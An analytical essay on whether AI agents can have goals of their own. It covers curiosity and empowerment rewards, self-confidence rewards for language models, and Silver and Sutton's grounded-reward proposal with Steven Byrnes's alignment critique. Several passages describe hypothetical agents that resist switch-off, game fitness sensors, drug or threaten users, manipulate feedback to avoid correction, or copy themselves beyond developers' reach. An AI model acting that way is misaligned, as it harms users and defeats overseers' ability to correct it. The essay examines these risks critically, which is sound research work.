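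Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, returned to these experiments and asked whether a habit could have an identity of its own, beyond that of the organism. If walking in a certain way strengthened the connections that produce that walk, and those connections faded without use, the habit would need the robot's activity to survive, even if the robot's body didn't. A machine might then have its own norms without a metabolism, though it is less clear why a habit's survival should matter to the robot.

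### What would satisfy both sides?

Some theories of agency require very little for such a reward to be the agent's own. On Butlin's account, an agent that learned how its actions affect its later energy would have energy as a goal, even if the energy were only a number in a program and the agent couldn't die.

An enactivist would want the machine's activity to produce or repair the parts it depends on, and the reward to follow the real condition of those parts. The match needn't be perfect, since animals find saccharin rewarding even though it doesn't nourish them. The set point should also come from what the machine needs, and engineers could test this by changing those needs. Suppose they fitted a robot with a battery that overheats above a charge of 8. A robot with a stored set point of 10 would still be rewarded for charging from 8 to 10, although this now damages it. If the set point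 depended on the robot's own organisation, it should fall, at least after some experience with the new battery.

If a machine passed these tests and also learned from its reward, both sides could accept that the reward was its own. I think this is a reasonable standard, but none of the systems described here comes close to meeting it.

Even then, the machine wouldn't share its designer's other goals. It might collect cans if the designer rewarded it with electricity, but only to get the electricity. It would probably also have a reason to resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction more readily because it shared our priorities. They have no experiment comparing the two, and the Possessor let its Partner go hungry although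 both needed food.

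## Do curiosity and empowerment give an agent goals of its own?

A machine rewarded for meeting its needs still depends on a designer to decide what those needs are. Researchers have tried to reduce the designer's role by computing reward from the agent's own learning, or from how much control it has over what it observes. The same formula can then work in a maze, a video game or a kitchen, and the agent finds out for itself which places and objects bring reward.

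### Rewarding surprise

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict the consequences of its actions. One neural network turns each image the agent sees into a list of features, φ. Another predicts which features will follow the agent's action, and this prediction is φ̂. The reward is half the squared distance between the two, multiplied by a constant, η:

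r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

Suppose η is 1 and there are two features. If the network predicts (1, 0) and the next image's features are (1, 2), the squared distance is 4 and the reward is half that, 2. After training on this error, the network might predict (1, 1.5) next time, and the reward would fall to 0.125. Because the same event produces less reward as it becomes familiar, this reward is Markov only if the state includes what the network has learned.

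In a simulated maze, the agent got an ordinary reward only on reaching a goal about 270 steps away. Without curiosity it never succeeded, and with curiosity it learned to succeed every time. The researchers also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying stopped it from seeing anything new. It got no further than a pit that it could cross only with a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

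*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the method in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without telling the agents their scores or when a game had ended. The curious agents scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers computed the features. Random play is a low standard, but one agent also found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., and when curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, they learned to keep the ball going for so long that the game program broke down.

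The agents had no separate penalty for dying. They avoided it because it took them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict and which therefore gave them little curiosity reward.

In a few games, including Atlantis, curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents usually score well because game designers guide players towards new things as they progress. The agents found their own way through these games, but the designers had already linked exploration to higher scores.

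### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck on something it can never learn to predict. Suppose it watches tosses of a fair coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. The agent keeps earning that reward however much it learns, so it could watch the coin forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent keeps watching static.

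Pathak and colleagues' features solve part of the problem. The network that produces them is trained to predict which action the agent took from the images before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with this prediction, so the network isn't trained to represent them. When the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the agent still got a perfect score in the maze. A version that predicted the raw image did much worse.

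This protection can fail if the agent causes the noise. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents learned much more slowly, though some eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. A new channel is good evidence that the agent has just taken that action, which may be why the features didn't filter it out.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. They took a neural network with random weights, f, and never trained it. It turns each observation, x, into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to produce the same numbers, and the agent's reward is the error:

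r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network's error is usually large for unfamiliar observations and small for familiar ones. The agent no longer has to predict how the coin will land. The fixed network always gives one set of numbers for a picture of heads and another for tails, so the second network can learn both, and the reward fades. A television that never repeated an image might still keep the reward from fading, because every image would be new.

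The researchers tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to avoid traps and collect keys for long stretches between rewards. An agent given extra reward for errors in predicting what would happen next averaged only 400 points. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent standing in a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next.

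The agent averaged 8,152 points with the random-network reward, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm with no added reward and 4,753 for an average human player. Burda and colleagues reported in 2018 that their method was the first to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Newer methods have since done better. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), for example, outperformed both random network distillation and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest.

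The agent's curiosity was still short-sighted. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors but only four keys, and the player needs to save two keys for the last two doors. The agent rarely did this, because opening the nearer doors brought reward sooner. Once it had collected the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that it had seen relatively few such dangers, so they still seemed new.

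### Rewarding learning progress

An agent could instead get reward for improving its predictions. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argued that data is interesting to an observer while the observer is learning to predict or compress it better. On this view, random noise is boring because there is nothing to learn, and a fully understood pattern is boring because there is nothing left to learn. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, classified the various ways of computing such rewards. One kind, as *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises it, is proportional to the improvement in prediction. In its simplest form:

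r = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose an agent can visit three rooms. One has a television showing static, one has a puzzle it can learn to solve, and one is already familiar.

| Room | Prediction error on four visits | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Familiar room | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

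An agent rewarded for its prediction errors does best by watching the static, whereas one rewarded for improving its predictions does best by working on the puzzle and should leave when it has nothing more to learn.

The drawback is that progress is hard to measure. In a video game, an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so it has to judge which experiences are similar enough to compare. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure progress, and a year later Burda and colleagues wrote that the existing methods required a lot of computation and were difficult to scale up.

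### Keeping options open

Curiosity rewards depend on what an agent learns, whereas empowerment depends on what it could do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations:

E = max I(Aₜⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aₜⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensor registers afterwards. I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information the observation gives about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. For example, an agent that can see two lights has one bit of empowerment if each of two buttons always turns on a different light, and none if the lights come on at random whatever it presses.

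When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent in a large square room can sense its position and can either stay put or move one square in any of four directions. From an open square it can reach five squares, including its own, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. Along a wall there are four outcomes, or 2 bits. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the most empowerment will leave the corner and then the wall, though nobody told it to avoid either.

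Looking further ahead increases the difference. With two steps, the agent can reach 13 squares from the middle of the room (3.70 bits) but only six from the corner (2.58 bits).

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* also puts a box on an open grid. In five steps, an agent far from the box can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. If the box can't move, it blocks some routes, so empowerment is lower near it. If the agent can push the box, it can produce many more combinations of its own position and the box's, and its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. But if the agent's sensor doesn't register the box, pushing the box doesn't increase its empowerment.

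The designer therefore still affects what the agent seeks by choosing its sensor and how many steps it looks ahead. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) expresses this choice as a mathematical term that selects which parts of the future the agent tries to control.

Static on a television doesn't increase empowerment, because the agent's actions don't affect the static. But suppose our agent stands in an open square beside a working remote control with a button for each of ten channels. It can now also switch to any of the nine other channels, which raises its possible outcomes to 14 and its empowerment to 3.81 bits. Empowerment depends only on what the agent could do, so the agent could stand beside the remote forever without pressing a button.

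Klyubin and colleagues describe the empowerment principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They suggest it might have helped animals survive, since an animal with more options has more ways to deal with whatever happens next. It is less useful as an agent's only aim, because options are valuable mainly to an agent that will eventually use one.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* compares empowerment with plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Since the environment's outputs are the agent's observations, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. An agent's own plasticity and empowerment can conflict. Suppose a robot always turns left at a green light and right at a red one. The lights completely determine its turns, so the turns can't add new information to the environment. If the robot decides by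 coin toss instead, its turns can influence what happens next, but the lights no longer influence the robot.

The paper speculates that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. A working thermostat would then qualify, because the temperature affects its heater and the heater affects the temperature. This definition doesn't require the thermostat to have a goal, let alone one of its own.

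### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also generate specific goals and practise reaching them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate both their own goals and the signals they learn from. Colas and colleagues developed this approach further in 2022.

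An autotelic agent generates its own goals, whereas DeepMind's researchers generated the goals for the XLand agents. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) says that such an agent needs a way to choose a goal at the start of each attempt, a policy that takes the goal as an input, and a reward function that checks whether the agent has succeeded.

An agent can choose among goals by favouring those on which it is improving fastest. Suppose a kitchen robot's success rate has recently risen from 95% to 96% at opening a drawer and from 30% to 50% at stacking cups, but has stayed at 0% at catching a fly. If it practises each goal in proportion to how much it has improved, it will spend about 95% of its time on cups and none on the fly. As it gets better at stacking cups, its progress will slow, and it will move on to another goal.

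Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, hope that agents of this kind will progress from easy goals to harder ones until they have mastered everything they can achieve. They also stress that it matters how the agent represents goals. If our robot could represent only the positions of objects, for example, it could decide to move a cup but not to make somebody laugh.

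### Rewarding a model for its confidence

Language models can also produce their own reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero but replaces the check for a correct answer with the model's confidence. Training then makes the more confident responses more likely.

Their measure, self-certainty, is based on how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal. If there are V possible tokens and the model gives token j the probability pⱼ, this distance is

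KL(U‖p) = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

where U gives every token the same probability and Σ adds up over all the tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the score is 0. If it gives one of them 0.9, the score is 0.51, and if it gives one 0.99, the score is 1.61. The score is the same whether the likelier token is right or wrong.

Training a model to be more confident can work if the model is usually more confident when it is right. But if it confidently keeps making the same mistake, the training will make it more confident in that mistake. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The model's reasoning improved at first, but its performance suddenly collapsed after prolonged training. A model can get a perfect score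 for agreement by giving the same answer to every question.

Prediction errors are harder to fake in this way because the next observation comes from the environment. A reward that depends only on the model's own output has no such check, so making the reward more internal can make it a worse guide to the truth.

### Choosing the goals and choosing the standard

The kitchen robot generates its own goals but not the standard by which it selects them. When it decides to practise stacking cups, it has set that goal itself in a fairly ordinary sense, since nobody gave it that task. But it chose cups because it was improving at stacking them, and a designer had decided to reward improvement.

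Some accounts of agency, such as Butlin's, set conditions on how an agent learns from feedback but don't require the agent to choose that feedback. A curiosity-driven Atari agent that learned to pass through predictable rooms to reach surprising ones would meet these conditions as well as an agent that learned from the game's score.

Froese and Ziemke think an agent's standards should come from the agent itself, and they objected to giving robots values from outside. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, answer that empowerment could be a "truly intrinsic value function". It depends only on the relationship between an agent's actions and its sensors, so nobody has to specify a task. It also changes with the agent's body, so if a robot loses a wheel, its empowerment falls without anyone rewriting its reward.

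Guckelsberger and Salge also connect empowerment with survival. A switched-off robot can't affect anything it senses, so its empowerment is zero even if its battery is full. A robot that tried to maintain its empowerment would therefore try to stop people from switching it off. They argue that a system which keeps its empowerment above zero maintains its own organisation, as enactivists require. But they concede that maximising empowerment doesn't by itself make an agent's existence precarious.

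This concession is serious because the agent in the square room has at least 1.58 bits of empowerment at every position, so it can keep its empowerment above zero without doing anything.

Empowerment becomes much more like an agent's own standard if losing control would also destroy the agent. It may then summarize what the agent has to protect better than energy level does, since a robot that can't move can still have plenty of energy. But the agent would then meet the enactivist condition because it could be destroyed, and a designer would have to arrange that vulnerability separately from the empowerment objective.

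Enactivists have suggested another source of standards. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses agents whose stable, self-sustaining patterns of action and perception could be a basis for values and norms. These patterns would be like the habits Di Paolo considered, which last only as long as the agent keeps practising them. Curiosity rewards seem badly suited to producing such habits, because an activity stops earning reward once it becomes routine.

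### Is human curiosity different?

Evolution may have given humans their curiosity, as *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* suggests, just as it gave animals their other rewards. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a student who does maths homework because it is interesting, while a classmate does it for the grade. We would normally say the first student's interest is her own, even though she didn't choose what interests her.

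Researchers don't know exactly what human curiosity rewards. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* describes research on infants' curiosity as relatively scarce and lists learning progress as one of several possible mechanisms. But if babies used the same formula as the kitchen robot, few people would conclude that their curiosity belonged to evolution and not to them.

One difference is that people can judge their own curiosity. Someone who realises that she spends every evening reading gossip about strangers may decide it isn't worth knowing and stop. The curious Atari-playing programs could not question whether surprise was worth pursuing. An engineer could let a program revise its own reward formula, but the program would need some standard for deciding which revisions were improvements. If the designer supplied that standard, the same objection would apply.

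People face a version of this regress too. The woman who gives up gossip probably cares more about her work or her friends, and she didn't choose all of those concerns from nothing. If a goal is our own only when we created every standard behind it, nobody has any goals of their own. A more reasonable requirement is that an agent can use some of its concerns to criticise its other concerns. An agent with only one reward formula can't do this, but an agent with several competing concerns might.

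An enactivist would add that a curious human has a body that can be harmed. A child who climbs onto a roof to see the view might fall, and the fall would be bad for the child even if it was interesting. Dying was bad for the curious Atari agents only because it returned them to the start of the game, which they had already seen.

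## Do rewards measured from the world answer the objections?

A language model rewarded for its own confidence can score well while being wrong, because nothing outside the model checks its answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want an agent's reward to come instead from what its actions do in the world, and they call such rewards grounded.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI developers will soon run out of human writing that could improve a strong system, and that this writing doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. An agent that learns from its own experience produces new data as it improves. The paper's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, generated about 100 million more by trial and error,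 and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want an agent to have one long stream of experience, so that it can pursue a goal for months or years and learn throughout. When they wrote, chatbots mostly treated each conversation separately. Besides producing text, the agent would run code, operate a telescope or control a robot arm. It would also plan with a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions. A health assistant's world model might predict how a recommendation to join a gym would change the user's heart rate and sleep.

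### Judging a plan or measuring its results

Developers often reward language models according to human judgements. For example, an expert might read a health assistant's exercise plan and decide whether it is good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the expert decides before anyone knows what the plan will do. A grounded reward would be based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity after following the plan. A language tutor's reward could come from exam results, and a global warming agent's from carbon dioxide levels.

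They argue that prejudgement limits what an agent can discover. If the expert wrongly believes that short workouts are useless, training will steer the assistant away from them, even if they would help users more than long ones.

People can still provide grounded rewards if they judge after experiencing the consequences. Someone who eats a cake and says it is tasty reports a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe predicts that the cake will be good.

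Measuring rewards from the world has drawbacks that the proposal mostly leaves out. If an agent invented a cleaner way to make cement, the effect on global carbon dioxide readings would be almost undetectable, because everything else people do affects them far more. Somebody also has to try a plan before anyone can measure its results. A doctor can reject a lethal dose by reading the prescription, but a reward based on the patient's health would fall only after the patient had taken it. A good world model might predict the harm, but until we can rely on its predictions, human prejudgement is most useful where mistakes are irreversible.

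### Letting the user change the reward

Silver and Sutton list many signals that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, hunger and energy consumption. They repeat the 2021 argument that maximising even one of these might produce broad intelligence. But they accept that people seemingly couldn't steer an agent with one fixed signal towards whatever they want.

They therefore suggest that a neural network could calculate the reward. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single number. If the user asked for help getting fitter, the number might depend on her heart rate, sleep and steps. Her later feedback would adjust how the network combined them.

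Suppose the network simply adds up three signals, each with a weight:

reward = a × (fall in resting heart rate) + b × (extra hours of sleep a night) + c × (extra thousands of steps a day)

All the weights start at 1, and the assistant is choosing between two plans:

| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening runs | 4 beats a minute | −1 hour | 5,000 | 8 | 5 |
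| Morning walks | 2 beats a minute | 0.5 hours | 3,000 | 5.5 | 7 |

The assistant recommends evening runs. A month later, the user complains that she is exhausted and rates her satisfaction at 3 out of 10. The system raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 4, which makes walks a better plan than runs. If her next rating is 8, the system keeps the new weight.

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the assistant chooses plans that improve the measured signals, and at the upper level, the system chooses weights that improve the user's satisfaction. They hope that a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning, because the assistant gets new readings every day but needs a rating only occasionally.

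A single complaint gives the system little evidence about the cause, though. The user might be exhausted because she sleeps less, because the runs are too hard, or because she has a new baby. The system could try different weights and see which ones please her, but if she gives one rating a month, it could try only twelve sets a year. Silver and Sutton present the idea as a sketch and don't explain how to solve this problem.

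### Several signals and one number

The assistant still has to combine its signals, so grounding doesn't remove the problem of scalarisation. Heart-rate data can't determine how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. In this proposal, that value comes from the user's ratings, so she never has to state it herself.

This is better than a fixed weighted sum in two ways. A neural network can learn other rules, such as the stranded hiker's rule that only the scarcer supply counts. The assistant can also adapt quickly when priorities change, because its world model predicts heart rate, sleep and steps separately. After the complaint, it only had to recalculate the two totals. Vamplew and colleagues wanted vector rewards largely for this reason. The proposal gives them much of what they wanted, although the agent still maximises a single number.

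It works less well when many people have a stake in the result. The fitness assistant has one user, who can decide whether sleep matters more than steps. An agent rewarded for lowering carbon dioxide might raise the price of fuel for millions of people who disagree about whether that is worthwhile. Their satisfaction ratings wouldn't settle how to weigh one person's complaint against another's.

Grounding also helps little with goals that no Markov reward can express. A record of the past helps with some of them, but a sensor can't measure what would have happened otherwise. For example, the user may want never to become dependent on sleeping pills, but her tracker shows eight hours of sleep a night whether or not she could have slept without them. The world model could estimate what would happen if she stopped, but the reward would then depend on the agent's own prediction, which grounding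 was supposed to avoid.

### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people intend. He agrees that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the proposed rewards would make such systems extremely dangerous.

Measured signals are still open to reward hacking. Byrnes points out that a capable agent could raise its fitness reward by attaching the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drugging her so that she sleeps longer, or threatening to kill her unless she exercises. An agent that had five years to teach her Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner.

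In our example, shaking the tracker to register 40,000 extra steps earns a reward of 40, while the better honest plan earns 7. The user would probably notice and complain, and the system could reduce the weight on steps to 0. The assistant might then find a way to fool the sleep sensor.

The user's feedback is also a measurement. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that we can think of it as the agent's single overall reward, with the other signals as means to it. Byrnes replies that the agent could then get more reward by forcing or manipulating the user into giving better feedback. For example, an assistant might get a high rating by persuading its user that she looks fitter, without changing her fitness.

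He doesn't think bi-level optimisation solves the problem either. He imagines a system that chooses among reward functions with 100 adjustable weights, guided by a user who presses a "good" or "bad" button. He calls the set of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every available reward function is dangerous when an agent maximises it, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

The conclusion follows if every choice is dangerous, but Byrnes supports that premise only with examples and a challenge to propose a reward he can't find a way to game. The premise also depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that can only send messages can't steal a tracker, and one that plans poorly won't think of bribing an examiner. Byrnes accepts that developers can currently switch off a misbehaving agent, change its reward and try again, and expects this to keep working for some time. He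 thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

The health assistant shows how such a motive could arise. Under its original weights, the runs score 8 and the walks 5.5. If the assistant scores future plans with those weights and expects a complaint to make it switch from runs to walks, a complaint would lower the score by 2.5, so the assistant has a reason to keep the user from complaining. A designer could make it score future plans with whatever weights apply at the time, but then it would have a reason to encourage weights that are easy to satisfy. Silver and Sutton don't discuss this choice.

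In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that reward functions are written in code, not natural language. A network that reads the user's requests might partly overcome this. But the agent would then be trying to get a high score from another trained model, which is how DeepSeek ran into reward hacking.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of Byrnes's post, one reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes replied that they would probably fix the obvious cheating in current models without any new ideas. Another reader expected such fixes to work in every case that people test and to fail in more extreme ones. If so, success with today's assistants would be weak evidence about the agents Byrnes worries about.

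### Silver and Sutton's case for safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge some of the risks. An agent that acts on its own for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't reason in human terms may be harder to understand. But they think learning from experience could also make AI safer.

One argument for agents that keep learning is that they can adapt when the world changes. Such an agent might learn to work around broken hardware, or notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. This is an advantage over a system whose behaviour never changes. But an agent that can work around broken hardware may also be able to work around an off switch, so its goals matter a great deal.

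They also say people could correct a bad reward as they went along. An agent rewarded for making paperclips could get a different reward when people became concerned, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people change the goals they set for one another when they see somebody gaming the system, and admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Correcting the reward should work well for mistakes that people notice early and can reverse, but Byrnes's objection concerns agents that hide their mistakes or prevent the correction.

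Silver and Sutton's remaining argument is that the physical world slows AI progress. Even if an AI system designs a drug, the trials can't finish overnight. This is plausible for medicine but much less so for mathematics and software. AlphaProof could generate 100 million proofs because it didn't have to wait for the physical world, and Silver and Sutton themselves suggest using a simulator to look for stronger materials.

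Continual learning may also reduce goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would keep receiving rewards, unlike the frozen CoinRun player. As Byrnes says in the discussion of his post, an unfamiliar situation stops being unfamiliar once the agent has learned from it. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids. For example, a low reward comes too late if the agent's first mistake is to copy itself to a computer its developers can't reach.

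### The user's heart rate and the system's goal

A grounded reward depends on real consequences, but those consequences can all affect someone other than the agent. If the user has a heart attack, the assistant's reward may fall sharply, but the assistant will run as well as before. The heart reading matters to the user because her life depends on her heart. For an enactivist, measuring her heart more accurately doesn't make her health the assistant's own concern.

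They could choose a signal about the machine itself, such as energy consumption, which is on their list. The proposal would then be a version of the homeostatic rewards discussed earlier, and it would meet the enactivists' conditions only if the machine kept itself in existence through its own activity.

Sutton requires much less than this for a system to have a goal. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" but also said that the reward function is arbitrary, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He thinks large language models lack goals because predicting the next token doesn't influence what comes next. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing for a model to say, and so nothing for its knowledge to be about.

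Patel objected that models performing at gold-medal standard in the Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton granted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics differs from the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. His criticism is therefore strong against models that have only learned to predict text, and weaker against models also trained with reward. Models trained with reward do have a right thing to do, because he defines it as whatever gets reward.

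He also complained that language models don't learn from what happens to them in use. Patel replied that a model can notice an approach is failing and try another, but Sutton didn't count this as learning because the model itself doesn't change. He and Silver had set a looser standard a few months earlier, when they wrote that an agent may adapt either by changing its weights or by using feedback held in its memory. DeepMind's AdA used its memory to learn unfamiliar rules. Sutton is more convincing about long-term learning. A new employee gradually learns what a particular client likes, and nobody could have put all of that into a model's training data.

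Patel suggested that language models could be a good starting point for learning from experience, since they already get some answers right. Sutton said that starting from human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but that in practice researchers became locked into it. AlphaProof, which he and Silver had used as an example, started from human proofs.

A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accused Sutton of confusing intelligence with life, arguing that bacteria have goals but aren't intelligent, and that an intelligent servant could pursue goals that aren't its own. This seems unfair, since Sutton never says that a goal has to come from the agent. But the health assistant is like the servant, because it could be excellent at improving somebody's fitness without having any stake in it.

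Sutton also said in the interview that researchers have no good automated methods for making what an agent learns in one situation carry over properly to others. This is more awkward for the proposal, because *Welcome to the Era of Experience* had claimed that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. If Sutton is right, even a perfectly measured reward won't ensure that an agent pursues the intended goal in a new situation.

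### What has followed

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. It aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In April 2026, it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Junhyuk Oh, who worked with Silver on the computer-discovered learning rule, will run its reinforcement learning research. In June 2026, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Sutton and Khurram Javed started Oak Lab in 2026.

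As of early October 2026, neither organisation appears to have published results. The valuation reflects what investors expect from Silver, who has an outstanding record, but it isn't evidence that grounded rewards work.

Ineffable's agents could eventually provide a much better test of the 2021 conjecture than language models have. Sequoia Capital, an investor, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is using no human data and no pre-training, the stage in which language models learn to predict text. If one of these agents learned to use language because language brought more reward, nobody could attribute the ability to copying human writing.

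However, the user-steered reward is harder to build if the agent starts without human data, because a network can't turn "improve my fitness" into weights on heart rate and sleep unless it has learned something about what the words mean. The company could train that network separately on human language. The agent could instead learn language from the people it deals with, but it would need some other reward until it understood them. Byrnes's worry is also greatest for an agent trained without human data, because it would lack both of the sources of kindness he describes. He thinks today's language models are mostly kind because they learned from human writing, and that people are kind partly because of innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write as a reward.
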